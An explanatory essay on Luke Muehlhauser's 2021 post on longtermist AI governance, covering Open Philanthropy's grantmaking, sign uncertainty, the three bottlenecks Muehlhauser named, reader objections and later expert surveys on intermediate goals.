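# Luke Muehlhauser's 2021 essay "A personal take on longtermist AI governance"

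## Why Open Philanthropy was cautious about AI governance grants, 2015 to 2020

Luke Muehlhauser posted "A personal take on longtermist AI governance" in July 2021 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for discussing how to do the most good with limited money and time. He ran AI governance grantmaking at the foundation Open Philanthropy, but the essay gave his own views rather than the foundation's policy. He wrote it partly to explain why the program struggled to spend its money well. The central bottleneck of the three he named was that nobody knew which laws, safety practices or other nearer goals would improve the long-run outcome of advanced AI, and some of them might make it worse.

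Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, relied on the wealth of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna (Inside Philanthropy, *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, 2016). Its co-founder Holden Karnofsky wrote in *Our Progress in 2020 and Plans for 2021* that it had recommended over $200 million in grants in 2020, for causes ranging from global health and farm animal welfare to the risks of advanced AI. Muehlhauser joined in 2015, according to Coefficient Giving's page on him, after heading the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit concerned with the safety of very capable AI. He first worked as a research analyst, on subjects as varied as forecasting and animal consciousness.

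Open Philanthropy divided its AI grants into alignment and governance. Alignment grants paid for technical work on building systems that reliably do what their designers want, even once the systems are much more capable than the designers. Governance grants concerned the norms, policies, laws, processes, politics and institutions that shape how AI affects society. In a 2017 talk, *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, Daniel Dewey, then the program officer for AI, similarly distinguished the risk that AI systems misbehave from the risk that powerful actors respond badly to the arrival of such systems.

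Both kinds of grant were part of the foundation's longtermist giving. Longtermism is the view that which actions do the most good depends largely on their effects on the far future. Longtermists tend to worry most about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential.

That is why the program focused on "transformative AI" rather than AI in general. Karnofsky had introduced the term in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), and Muehlhauser later defined it as software with at least as profound an effect on the world's course as the Industrial Revolution. Readers kept taking this for something smaller, so in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* Muehlhauser charted six measures of human power and well-being across recorded history. Those measures changed far more after the Industrial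 Revolution than after the Black Death or the two world wars. The foundation put the chance of such AI by 2036 at 10% or more. The definition does not require a superhuman machine. In the worst case, a few narrow systems would qualify if the United States and Russia used them to automate parts of nuclear command and the systems set off a large nuclear war.

A foundation cannot directly bring about a good outcome from transformative AI, so it has to pick an intermediate goal, such as a law or a safety practice, that it believes will improve the eventual outcome.

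### Goals that could do harm

Karnofsky was already uneasy about this step when he made the case for the AI program in 2016. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he wrote that regulation at that time would probably be unhelpful or even counterproductive, because it could slow down useful systems that posed little danger or push research underground or abroad. He also saw that the foundation could unintentionally help bring about bad regulation, because people it paid to think about the misuse of AI would have a reason to draw as much attention as possible to their subject, and that attention could lead to regulation. But premature regulation was a risk with or without the foundation, so he wanted to fund credible public analysis of when governments should act, even if the analysts argued against government action. He saw few "shovel-ready" grants, however, and preferred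 work that looked useful across many possible futures.

Muehlhauser set out the reasons for this unease in December 2020 in Open Philanthropy's post *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, which the 2021 essay builds on. He gave two examples of goals that could turn out to be helpful or harmful.

Tighter regulation of AI in the United States and Europe, for example, might reduce catastrophic risks, but it might also increase them by giving an advantage to developers in states with lower safety standards and a less cooperative attitude. The net effect depends on how much development would move to those states and how careful they would be.

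His other example was faster AI development overall. The resulting economic growth could make politics less zero-sum, which should help countries and companies cooperate. But faster development would also leave less time to develop and test the technical and political safeguards that transformative AI would need. These effects had to be weighed against each other, and nobody had a good way to measure either.

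Muehlhauser asked whether funders should want a campaign to succeed. He used the term "sign uncertainty" for not knowing whether achieving a goal would do good or harm. He had met this problem more often in governance than in some of Open Philanthropy's other areas, such as its grants to machine learning researchers for alignment work, though it could arise there too.

A footnote to the post has the arithmetic. Take a $1 million grant with a 60% chance of achieving roughly nothing and a 40% chance of creating 100 units of some social benefit. Its expected value is

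0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 100 = 40 units, or $25,000 per unit.

Now take a $1 million grant with the same 40% chance of creating 100 units, but let some of the failures do damage: a 40% chance of nothing and a 20% chance of −100 units. The expected value becomes

0.4 × 0 + 0.2 × (−100) + 0.4 × 100 = 20 units, or $50,000 per unit.

The two grants are equally likely to succeed, but one of them can also backfire. Although that grant is twice as likely to do great good as great harm, its expected net benefit is half that of the other.

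Open Philanthropy was unusually willing to accept failure. In 2016 it set out its policy of "hits-based giving", under which it would back projects more than 90% likely to fail if the expected value was high enough. By that reasoning, a grant that certainly prevents 500 deaths is worth the same as one with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. But the failures in that comparison lose only the money spent. A big success can make up for many grants that achieve nothing, whereas a grant that does harm also cancels out part of the success. Open Philanthropy did tell its staff in 2016 to consider how much damage a misguided project could do, and Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving*, the current version of the policy, says more plainly that nearly all ambitious grants carry some chance of a negative outcome.

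The foundation could reject a grant with positive expected value because the money had better uses elsewhere or later. It applied a funding bar, the minimum expected benefit per dollar that a grant must reach before staff recommend it. If the bar is anywhere between $25,000 and $50,000 per unit of benefit, the foundation funds the grant that can only fail and rejects the one that can backfire, although both do good on average.

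In 2019, the foundation explained its bar for giving aimed at people alive today in *GiveWell's Top Charities Are (Increasingly) Hard to Beat*. The average American had about 100 times the income of the very poor people who receive cash from the charity GiveDirectly. If doubling anyone's income does that person the same amount of good, a dollar goes about 100 times as far with GiveDirectly's recipients. So a grant to benefit Americans had to return more than $100 for each dollar spent, and by 2019 the foundation was considering a standard ten times higher. For longtermist grants it had no settled figure. Muehlhauser wrote that staff were still working out what threshold to use, so they were relying on judgment when they decided that sign uncertainty put a governance goal below the bar.

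An extension of the same example, which does not come from Muehlhauser's post, suggests why a funder in this position would pay for research first. Suppose that research could show in advance whether the goal behind the backfiring grant was harmful. The funder would then skip the harmful fifth of cases, spend $800,000 on average, and still expect 40 units, at $20,000 each before the cost of the research. That is a lower cost per unit than even the grant that could do no harm, because the funder can spend the money it saves on something else. The funder could spend up to $200,000 on the research and do no worse than $25,000 per unit. This assumes that the research gives the right answer, and that the 20% stands for something a researcher could find out rather than bad luck. Both are a lot to assume for a question like the long-run effect of faster AI progress.

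### What the program paid for

Muehlhauser described four kinds of grant the program tended to favor. The kind that most directly addressed uncertainty about whether an action would help or harm was for research into how AI might develop, which capabilities could matter on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, and which intermediate goals would help. The main example was the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group with roots at Oxford University. In May 2020 it received $450,000 through the Good Ventures grant *Centre for the Governance of AI — General Support* to host two senior researchers and a postdoctoral researcher.

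The program also supported research and advocacy for the few goals that staff had come to believe in. One was to improve methods for gaining high assurance in AI systems, meaning strong grounds for confidence that they will behave as intended, and to make more people aware of how hard this is. Open Philanthropy gave the researcher Andrew Lohn $15,000 to write a paper on the robustness of machine learning in safety-critical uses. Open Philanthropy's *WestExec — Report on Assurance in Machine Learning Systems* describes a $540,000 contract with the consultancy WestExec for a report on how the US Department of Defense tests and verifies deep learning systems. Better testing seems unlikely to make transformative AI go worse, though it could if it made people trust systems they should not. Muehlhauser had no concrete list of goals to support in 2020 because his expectations were still changing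 too much. A tentative list of policy ideas followed only in 2023.

The program also favored field-building. In March 2020 it committed $593,540 to scholarships for people exploring careers in AI policy, according to Open Philanthropy's *Study and Training Related to AI Policy Careers — Scholarship Support*. A funder can train capable people before it knows what they should push for, and those people can change course as they learn more.

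The remaining kind was training and advice for governments, companies and other actors. In 2018, Open Philanthropy gave the Wilson Center, a nonpartisan policy forum in Washington, $400,000 for seminars on AI policy. It later gave another $368,440, which Good Ventures lists as *Wilson Center — AI Policy Seminar Series (February 2020)*.

By far the largest governance grant was also for advice, and it carried the risk Karnofsky had described. In January 2019 the foundation recommended $55 million over five years to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University under Jason Matheny, who had run the US intelligence community's research agency. Muehlhauser investigated the grant. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* argued that national security officials cared too much about technological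 superiority and too little about accidents and arms races, and that good advice could correct this. It also listed reservations, including that CSET could do harm by drawing attention to AI as a security matter and bringing on premature regulation. The foundation went ahead because it trusted Matheny's team to communicate carefully, and called the grant "an excellent bet". Enough expected benefit and enough trust in the people could therefore outweigh sign uncertainty, though the foundation published no probabilities of benefit or harm for this grant.

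The post also includes a table of every grant the foundation had made since 2015 at least partly to support AI governance. For each grant, Muehlhauser guessed what share supported governance rather than alignment or other work by the same grantee. The 37 entries break down by year as follows.

| Year | Over 90% governance | 35–90% | Under 35% | All grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
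| 2016 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 2017 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| 2018 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| 2019 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 2020 | 14 | 0 | 3 | 17 |
| Total | 22 | 4 | 11 | 37 |

The count jumps in 2020, but grant sizes vary so much that it is a poor measure of spending. The single entry for 2019 in the "over 90%" column is CSET's $55 million, while the GovAI, Lohn, WestExec, scholarship and Wilson Center awards described above total about $2.4 million. One of the four entries in the middle column is the $30 million that Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended for OpenAI, in a deal that also gave Karnofsky a seat on OpenAI's board. Muehlhauser explained that annual spending varied with available staff time and the opportunities that arose.

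Muehlhauser listed work that he suspected had improved the odds of a good outcome, such as studies of the semiconductor supply chain, proposals for cooperation between AI developers, newsletters, and career guides. Much of it was by people with no particular interest in transformative AI. He added in a footnote that each piece of work had presumably helped only very slightly, and that there was typically some uncertainty about whether it had helped or done harm.

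Muehlhauser's example of what success could look like came from nuclear policy. When the Soviet Union began to break up in 1991, it had more than 27,000 nuclear weapons. The Carnegie and MacArthur foundations funded a task force on proliferation, for which Ash Carter and colleagues wrote a report on who would control the arsenal. Carnegie's president arranged for them to brief Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. Later that year the senators introduced a bill, which Carter had helped draft, to pay for dismantling and securing the weapons. By 2013 the Nunn-Lugar program had eliminated more than 7,600 warheads.

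Muehlhauser cautioned that he meant only that governing a technology can greatly reduce a catastrophic risk, not that the dangers of AI resemble loose nuclear weapons or that arms control for AI was urgent. The two cases also differ in how clear their goals were, though he did not spell this out. Nunn recalled that he and Lugar built a consensus among senators within three or four weeks, and it surely helped that few people saw a reason to leave warheads unguarded. The AI governance program had money and could find experts, but it had very few goals as clear as securing warheads. Muehlhauser acknowledged that the program might never fund anything with as much impact.

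## The essay of July 2021: three bottlenecks and advice for working without a clear strategy

Muehlhauser wrote the December 2020 post for a general audience. He wrote its follow-up, *A personal take on longtermist AI governance*, for people who already knew the ideas of effective altruism and existential risk, and posted it on July 16, 2021 under the username lukeprog. He used "longtermist AI governance" to mean research, practice, advocacy and talent-building motivated by longtermism. As far as he knew, the term came from Allan Dafoe, the founder of GovAI.

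Muehlhauser wrote that since about 2015, the program had struggled to find enough good grants to spend money as quickly as it wanted. A funder in this position could hire people who share its outlook and trust their judgment, pay others to pursue specific goals, or fund research into which goals to pursue. His three bottlenecks explain why none of these approaches worked well.

### Why the program could not buy its way out

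There were very few longtermists to hire. Muehlhauser estimated that a few thousand people in the world would describe themselves as primarily longtermist, and even fewer had the interests, skills and experience for AI governance. In the *EA Survey 2019*, run by the research organization Rethink Priorities, 40.8% of the effective altruists who responded picked the long-term future when they had to choose a single cause. David Moss of Rethink Priorities used the same survey to estimate that there were about 6,500 active effective altruists. Muehlhauser multiplied the two numbers to get about 2,600 longtermists.

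Effective altruism has no membership list, so Moss worked backward from groups of roughly known size. For instance, 613 respondents belonged to the Effective Altruism Forum, which had about 1,522 active accounts. This and similar comparisons suggested that the survey had reached around 40% of the most involved people. It had 926 such respondents, which implies about 2,315 in total. For moderately involved people, Moss had to guess what share the survey had reached. A share of 30% would mean about 4,800 active effective altruists altogether, and 10% would mean about 9,600. His 90% interval for the total ran from 4,700 to 10,000. If 40% of them were longtermists, there were between 1,900 and 4,000 longtermists.

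The 40% is also uncertain. More involved people were more likely to answer the survey and gave higher priority to longtermist causes, so the share among all 6,500 was probably lower. Some respondents who picked the long-term future may not have been longtermists. Rethink Priorities found that 46% of those who rated climate change a top priority picked the long-term future when they could choose only one broad cause. But the calculation also leaves out longtermists who are not effective altruists. Muehlhauser acknowledged that his estimate could be too high or too low, and checked it with Moss before settling on "a few thousand". Even doubling it would hardly change the conclusion. For comparison, he cited about 700,000 registered Libertarian voters and 3.3 million vegetarians in the United States alone.

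Few people working on AI governance shared the program's focus. Open Philanthropy had conceded in 2020 that this was understandable, because transformative AI was speculative and beyond most organizations' planning horizons, and there might be nothing useful to do about it until later. Most of the program's governance grants still supported people who, as far as Muehlhauser knew, did not sympathize with longtermism. That can work well when the funder has a specific goal, because grantees need not care why the goal matters.

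Muehlhauser's second bottleneck was that the program lacked the strategic clarity and forecasting ability to tell which intermediate goals were worth funding, or even which would do more good than harm. With more clarity, he wrote, it could fund anyone who pursued the right goals effectively. Until then, a grantee's outlook matters more, because plans may need to change. A longtermist who learns that a new regulation would raise the risk of catastrophe has a reason to stop campaigning for it, while someone who wants the regulation for other reasons may carry on.

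The program had paid for some research into which goals to pursue, but the shortage of longtermists limited this work too. The third bottleneck was that it was hard to define projects that would clarify the choice of goals even if the researchers did not think from a longtermist perspective. In a minority of cases, this was partly because of information hazards, meaning that knowledge from the research could itself do harm. More often, it was because people approach a question differently depending on which outcomes they care about.

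Suppose, to use an example not in the essay, the funder asks an economist what stricter AI regulation in Europe would do. The economist might estimate its effect on investment and jobs over the next ten years. The funder wants to know whether dangerous development would move somewhere less careful, and how much that would change the chance of a catastrophe decades later. The funder can put this question in the contract, but the economist will still make many small decisions about what to include, and may make them with the more familiar question in mind.

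The research Muehlhauser had learned the most from suggests that this obstacle was not absolute. His list included OpenAI's and Open Philanthropy's studies of how soon very capable AI might arrive, Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, and CSET's work on the semiconductor supply chain. A trade analyst doesn't need any view about the far future to find out which countries make the machines that produce advanced chips. But someone first has to see that control over chips might be a way to govern AI, and that step is harder to delegate to an outsider.

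### What disagreement among experts shows

Muehlhauser's main evidence for the lack of strategic clarity was the hundreds of hours he had spent over the previous few years discussing possible goals with other "veterans" of longtermist AI governance. He reported very little consensus on which goals would do more good than harm, and perhaps even less consensus on some basic questions than there had been a few years earlier.

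One of these questions was whether faster AI progress raises or lowers existential risk. Another was whether a broadly superhuman system built by roughly current methods could be reliably aligned with human values. If it could not, a funder might want to support agreements against building such systems, whereas if alignment is easy, the funder might worry more about who controls them. The veterans also disagreed about the most likely paths to an existential catastrophe or to an extremely good outcome. Someone who expects an accident at a careless company will want different laws from someone who expects a war between great powers.

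Some disagreement is normal on questions that require forecasts over decades, and Muehlhauser was not sure anyone could make such forecasts successfully. Still, he had found it harder to reach agreement on AI governance than in Open Philanthropy's longtermist work on biosecurity and pandemics.

All of this is one insider's testimony about mostly private discussions. Muehlhauser did not say how many people he had talked to or how they divided on each question, so readers cannot check whether the field was evenly split or had a few dissenters. Clearer goals would have let him make more grants, so he had a reason to hope for a different answer, which makes his account more believable. He also suggested a harmless explanation for the apparent loss of consensus: the field had more veterans than before, and therefore more views.

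In a footnote, Muehlhauser distinguished strategic consensus from strategic clarity. Consensus is agreement among experts about which goals to pursue, while clarity is knowing enough about those goals to commit large amounts of time and money to them. Open Philanthropy did not need consensus to feel it had enough clarity to act. But he thought the two probably tend to go together, and that experts in this field disagreed because evidence could not easily settle the underlying questions.

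That does not follow from the disagreement alone. Some of the veterans could have been right, with good reasons, and failed to persuade the others. Experts can also disagree because some have never come across the relevant arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, found signs of this in the wider field. Although 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, many did not know specific AI safety concepts, and the least concerned tended to know them least. Perhaps learning the concepts makes people more worried, or people who doubt the risk see no point in reading about it. Either way, unfamiliarity is a poor explanation for disagreement among people who had worked on the subject for years.

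The Forecasting Research Institute's 2024 study *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* is a better test, because it made a serious attempt to resolve the disagreement. It brought together 22 forecasters and subject experts with opposing views. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the skeptical group put it at 0.12%. Neither moved much toward the other. The participants also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds the most, but they expected one of the best to close only about 5% of the gap. This supports Muehlhauser's view that such disputes are hard to settle with evidence, although these participants were arguing about the size of the risk, not which goals to pursue.

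It may make little immediate difference to a funder whether nobody knows the answer or somebody knows it but cannot prove it. If half the experts think slowing AI down would reduce the risk and half think it would increase it, a funder that cannot tell which half is wrong has little more to go on than if everyone were guessing. The distinction matters more for what the funder does next. If some experts already understand the problem, the funder should try to identify them, for instance by comparing their past forecasts with what happened. If nobody does, it has to pay for new research or wait for events to make the situation clearer.

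### Preparing for later influence

Muehlhauser thought that people were making progress on these bottlenecks and might see major breakthroughs within a few years. In the meantime, he offered longtermists advice that he called "fairly tentative". He hoped that some of them would think the situation through and do something quite different.

He advised them to choose projects and careers largely for what they would learn and could use later, including skills, credentials and a better sense of their strengths. The same reasoning lay behind the program's scholarships, since someone who has learned how legislators work can apply that knowledge to whichever law later looks best.

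Muehlhauser also suggested building credibility over many years of service, putting future influence ahead of immediate results. Once it was clearer which policies were good, people in trusted positions could help governments and companies adopt them. They would also learn from experience what incentives and constraints officials and executives face, which would make them better at working out a strategy. For people interested in US policy, he recommended the Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship, which was open to applicants who still knew little about the policy process.

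How well this works depends on when the important decisions come. Muehlhauser used "AI crunch time" for a period of 1 to 20 years when people might make the decisions that most affect the outcome of transformative AI. He thought that if crunch time came before 2100, it would most likely begin between 2025 and 2060 and last 2 to 15 years. He declined to argue for these guesses. He also gave no probability that crunch time would come before 2100, or that it would begin within his range, so the forecast is hard to score.

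How long someone has to follow his advice depends on where in this range crunch time falls. A 22-year-old who started a career in 2021 would be 26 at the beginning of the range, having barely started to earn trust, and 61 at the end, when they could have spent decades earning it. Muehlhauser added that many of the most important decisions might come before crunch time, though they could be hard to recognize far in advance. The early end of the range has since become a practical concern. In Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the head of that work wrote that many experts now think transformative AI may arrive sooner than they had expected, potentially within a few years. The term "crunch time" is still in use, for example in a 2026 interview with Ajeya Cotra, a senior advisor at the foundation, by the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours.

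Muehlhauser expected technology and national security policymakers in the United States, China and a few other places to make many of the crucial decisions. The other places might include Britain and the European Union, as well as the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan, which lead in key parts of the semiconductor supply chain. He also expected leading AI companies with very large amounts of computing power to matter. He gave Google, Microsoft and Amazon as examples, but not OpenAI, one of the foundation's grantees. A few chip companies might be important too, such as the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, ASML.

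### More people and better-prepared research

Longtermists could also tackle the shortage of people directly. Muehlhauser suggested promoting longtermism to key audiences and helping existing longtermists develop relevant skills. Those who had built credibility might reach positions where they could hire others. More longtermists would give the program more people to fund, but would not necessarily make its goals clearer. The veterans already cared about the long-term future, yet they may have agreed with one another less as their number grew.

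Muehlhauser was more discouraging about the other option, which was to do the missing research on strategy. Several people, including him, had tried over the previous few years, and he was not sure that the field had much more clarity as a result. Whether a goal is worth pursuing depends on many factors, and researchers had studied only a few of them in depth. A useful answer also has to be correct, convince other people and be thorough enough to act on. One reader replied the next day that hardly anyone had tried such work and that it might be easier than Muehlhauser thought.

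In most cases, Muehlhauser recommended preparing before attempting this research by studying many relevant topics, discussing them in depth with veterans, and working in a key government or a leading AI lab, ideally both. Otherwise, people could take a narrow question from someone with more of this experience, even if they did not fully understand why the answer would be useful. The preparation would give researchers a realistic picture of what governments and companies can do. But it would take years, and people who spend years inside an institution may come to share its assumptions about what is possible.

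He thought it was worth studying how other dangerous industries use "defense in depth", which means relying on several overlapping safeguards so that one failure does not cause a disaster. If four independent safeguards each miss one accident in ten, only one in 10,000 gets past all four. Real safeguards are rarely that independent. For instance, a company in a hurry might skip several checks at once.

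In a long footnote, Muehlhauser traced the idea from military strategy to nuclear reactors, aviation, surgery and laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. He then listed 17 safeguards that high-stakes AI projects might combine. Many concerned security, including background checks and secure hardware to protect a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, which a thief would need to copy it. Others were technical methods for supervising AI systems or gaining confidence in how they will behave. He also listed whistleblowing policies, procedures for deciding when to involve a government, and tools for verifying that other developers are keeping their agreements.

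The footnote shows roughly which safeguards he already thought worth studying, though he did not present them as goals for Open Philanthropy to fund. Some could have mixed effects. For example, legal mechanisms that help developers keep control of their technology might keep it away from reckless users but also concentrate power in a few companies. Protecting model weights from theft is easier to support because people can favor it whether they want AI progress to speed up or slow down.

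## Objections and attempts to find agreed goals, 2021 to early 2023

A commenter called weeatquince, who had experience of helping governments make long-term decisions, thought research on strategy might be easier than Muehlhauser had suggested. They agreed that the field lacked clarity about its goals, but gave three reasons for believing that almost nobody had tried to work out those goals.

The commenter weeatquince compared AI governance with fields such as forestry and risk management, where people routinely plan decades ahead. weeatquince had seen impressive forecasts and trend analyses from longtermists, but very little of what planners in those fields do to choose goals. A basic step would be to list the plausible goals. Planners can then test their options against several possible futures, or identify the assumptions a plan depends on so that they notice when one fails. They also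 run tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through an imagined crisis.

The second reason came from conversations about research gaps with people at GovAI, CSET, the Future of Life Institute and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. They had repeatedly told weeatquince that nobody was doing this kind of policy research, or that it was another organization's job.

The commenter weeatquince had found it fairly easy to identify goals that seemed likely to help. One was for the people with influence over AI to be well equipped to make good decisions when "crunch time" came. This goal led to more specific policies, such as clear lines of responsibility when armed forces buy AI software. The commenter thought that if governments regulated AI, experts should lead the work and the rules should concern outcomes. Weeatquince would have been surprised if other longtermists disagreed.

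Muehlhauser, replying as lukeprog two days later, wrote that they did disagree. He accepted that little such work was under way at any given time, but said that people had done a fair amount of it in private over the years and that it had usually failed to convince anyone not already sympathetic to its conclusions. He added that there was no consensus even on making governments better informed about AI policy, which some experts thought could do harm and others thought harmless but unlikely to be decisive.

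Muehlhauser mostly conceded that few people were doing the work, which is what the commenter weeatquince's reading and conversations could show. That evidence did not establish that the work was tractable. To argue that it was, weeatquince relied on having found it easy to think of goals, but the difficulty Muehlhauser described comes later, when researchers have to persuade people who start from different beliefs.

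Muehlhauser's evidence is hard to assess because the work was private. It may have failed because the questions are too difficult, or because a few people worked on them briefly and never tried the methods weeatquince listed. Keeping the work private also makes it harder for critics to find mistakes and for later researchers to build on it. Weeatquince thanked him and asked to see more such work in public.

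The proposed goal also shows why people can agree on a broad goal without getting much guidance from it. An official who is well equipped to make good decisions about AI still has to decide whether to slow it down, and the field's veterans disagreed about that. Clear responsibility for military software is a more specific goal and hard to object to, but it may not affect the long-run outcome much. A funder can reject a goal for that reason alone, because a grant can fall below the funding bar if its benefit is too small, even if it poses no risk of harm.

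### Whether the work requires longtermism

In June 2022, Michael Wiebe questioned the phrase "from a longtermist perspective", which Muehlhauser used eight times in the essay. Wiebe guessed that it marked a division of labor. Longtermists, who give full weight to future generations, would work on extinction, while everyone else would deal with harms such as racial bias in software that predicts reoffending. He found this misleading because extinction would also kill everyone alive today, and people do not need to be longtermists to want to prevent that.

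Vasco Grilo replied in October 2023 that this holds only if the risk of extinction is high. At a risk of 1% per century (about 1 in 10,000 per year), humanity could expect to survive about 10,000 years, or 333 generations. A risk that small has little effect on the life expectancy of people alive now or their children.

Many people in the field thought the risk from AI was much higher. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* describes an earlier survey in which people working on AI safety and governance typically gave about a 5% chance of an AI-related catastrophe within 50 years. That is roughly 1 in 1,000 per year, ten times Grilo's figure, although such a catastrophe would not necessarily kill everyone. Even Grilo's 1 in 10,000 annual chance of extinction amounts to 800,000 expected deaths a year, given a population of about 8 billion. Someone who gave no weight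 to future generations could still consider that a serious problem.

Longtermism matters more when reducing the risk would harm people alive today. Suppose that delaying advanced AI by ten years would lower the chance of extinction by one percentage point. That would save 80 million people alive now, in expectation. But about 60 million people die each year, or 600 million over the delay. If earlier AI would have led to medicine that prevented more than about 13% of those deaths, the delay would lose more lives than it saved. A longtermist would also count the generations that extinction would prevent, and could still favor the delay. So two people who agree on every forecast may disagree about whether to slow AI progress.

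For most purposes, though, the foundation came to a view close to Wiebe's. In 2023 it renamed its longtermist work "global catastrophic risks". That October, in *AMA*, a question-and-answer session about new jobs at the foundation (Cotra, Hazell and colleagues, 2023), Ajeya Cotra said that people did not need a longtermist philosophy to work on risks from AI or biology, and that the new name did not reflect a sharp break in how the foundation operated. Muehlhauser added that "global catastrophic risks" was the original name for this part of the foundation, and pointed to posts from 2015 and 2018. In the 2021 essay, he had called "longtermist AI governance" the more precise term.

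This weakens Muehlhauser's case for the first bottleneck, the shortage of longtermists. He cared about a grantee's outlook because plans might have to change. But someone who fears that AI will kill their children has the same reason to abandon a dangerous policy as someone who worries about people thousands of years from now. His estimate of a few thousand longtermists therefore left out potential grantees who worried about catastrophe for more ordinary reasons.

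It is unclear how many suitable people this adds. Concern about catastrophe does not give anyone experience in government or knowledge of machine learning.

### What strategic clarity requires

In 2022, Matthijs Maas, who researches the governance of advanced AI, proposed that the missing clarity had three parts: a detailed account of the problem, knowledge of the options for dealing with it, and a way to compare those options, which requires some idea of what success would look like. His later literature review, *Advanced AI governance*, sorts research in much the same way, into work on problems, options and proposals. The breakdown helps explain how good research could accumulate without making the choice of goals much clearer. CSET's work on semiconductors, for instance, helped show how governments could restrict access to advanced chips, but whether they should depends on which dangers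 matter most and what the restrictions are meant to achieve.

Maas also questioned whether everyone needed to agree. Groups with different plans might each have a clear strategy, and the field could benefit from the variety as long as they did not seriously undermine one another. This would let a funder act without consensus, and it works for goals such as better security and testing, which different groups can pursue side by side. But if one group wants to speed AI up and another wants to slow it down, the funder would be paying each to undo the other's work.

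### A survey of 53 goals

Open Philanthropy also paid for research on the problem. It recommended a $612,185 contract with Rethink Priorities for AI governance projects, partly because the results might inform its own grantmaking strategy. Muehlhauser investigated the contract. Open Philanthropy also recommended $2,728,319 over two years to expand the research.

One project the foundation commissioned from Rethink Priorities was a survey of people in the field. In *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, MichaelA and MaxRa (2023) presented it as an attempt to increase strategic clarity, citing Muehlhauser's posts of 2020 and 2021. In October and November 2022, they sent it to 229 people they had reason to believe were knowledgeable about longtermist AI governance, and received 107 responses (47%).

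In the survey, the researchers asked respondents how they would feel about funding going to each of 53 possible intermediate goals, and which other goals they would suggest. Each goal was meant to be more specific than "reduce existential AI accident risk" but less specific than a particular intervention. The researchers illustrated this level of detail with examples from global health and development, such as "develop better/cheaper malaria vaccines". The 53 goals formed the kind of list that weeatquince had looked for a year earlier and had not found.

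Respondents also estimated the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI and when transformative AI would arrive. They were also asked for their "theory of victory", meaning their main high-level plan for how humanity could manage transformative AI and get good, lasting outcomes. The research group Convergence Analysis later described three such plans without choosing between them. Countries could agree to stop AI development beyond some threshold. They could give a single well-controlled AI system, or an agency that uses one, the power to prevent a catastrophe. Or developers could prioritize defensive technology so that it stays ahead of offensive technology.

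A person's plan affects which nearer goals look useful. An international halt, for example, requires tight control of computing power, but someone whose plan relies on defensive technology may worry that the same controls would hold back its developers. Asking respondents about their plans as well as their goals could therefore help explain why they disagreed.

MichaelA and MaxRa announced the survey in March 2023 but put the results in a separate folder, asked readers to request access, and set a policy on sharing the contents. In July, MichaelA opened the folder to anyone with the link but kept the policy. The folder was opened partly because of a changed view of the risks and benefits, and partly because it had apparently reached the maximum number of individual users.

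The announcement therefore does not show which goals had wide support, which ones respondents thought harmful, or how far apart their risk estimates were. It cannot confirm or refute Muehlhauser's claim of "very little consensus". MichaelA and MaxRa, who had seen the answers, still described limited strategic clarity as a key bottleneck, which weakly supports his claim. But they wrote this to explain why they had run the survey, not as a finding.

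To test the claim, a reader would need to see the distribution of ratings for each goal, because an average can hide important disagreement. On an imaginary scale from −3 (very harmful) to +3 (very good), a goal that everyone rates +1 has the same average as a goal that two-thirds of respondents rate +3 and one-third rate −3. A funder worried about doing harm should treat these two goals very differently.

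The response rate also leaves much room for error. Suppose that 86 of the 107 respondents, or 80%, supported some goal. Support among all 229 people would be 38% if the 122 who did not respond all opposed it, and 91% if they all supported it. Neither extreme is likely, but busy officials and company staff may have been less willing to answer, and they may see the goals differently from full-time researchers.

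The choice of sample also limits what a survey of this kind can show a funder, which is what the field believes, not whether those beliefs are right. People who know a lot about longtermist AI governance tend to read the same work and talk to one another, so they could agree on a goal because they share a mistaken assumption. Strong disagreement among them would be more informative, because it would have persisted despite that contact. Some respondents were probably also rating goals they worked on themselves.

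### Where experts did agree

A few months later, GovAI found much more agreement on a different question. In *New Survey*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues reported the views of 51 experts from academia, civil society and "AGI labs", the companies trying to build artificial general intelligence. They asked whether these companies should adopt each of 50 safety and governance practices, and majorities agreed with all but one. According to *Towards best practices in AGI safety* (2023), 98% agreed that the companies should assess risks before releasing a system, test it for dangerous capabilities, let outsiders audit it, restrict how people use it, and have testers deliberately try to make it fail ("red teaming").

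These results count against a broad reading of Muehlhauser's claim. By May 2023, experts agreed on many things that a careful AI company should do. But people can support most of these practices, like protecting model weights from theft, without having a view on how fast AI should progress. The experts could also agree that companies should allow audits but disagree about whether governments should require them. A legal requirement might push development to less careful countries, but a voluntary standard might not affect the companies that most need auditing.

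Opinion may also have changed between the two surveys. OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, just as the Rethink Priorities survey ended. A Rethink Priorities researcher later wrote that this and other events had greatly changed the work needed in AI governance, partly by creating openings for new policy. The researcher said the report might now seem to have odd omissions, but still thought it useful as an overview for people who already knew the basics. Two training programs had put the report on their reading lists.

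## From uncertainty to policy proposals and larger grants, 2023 to 2026

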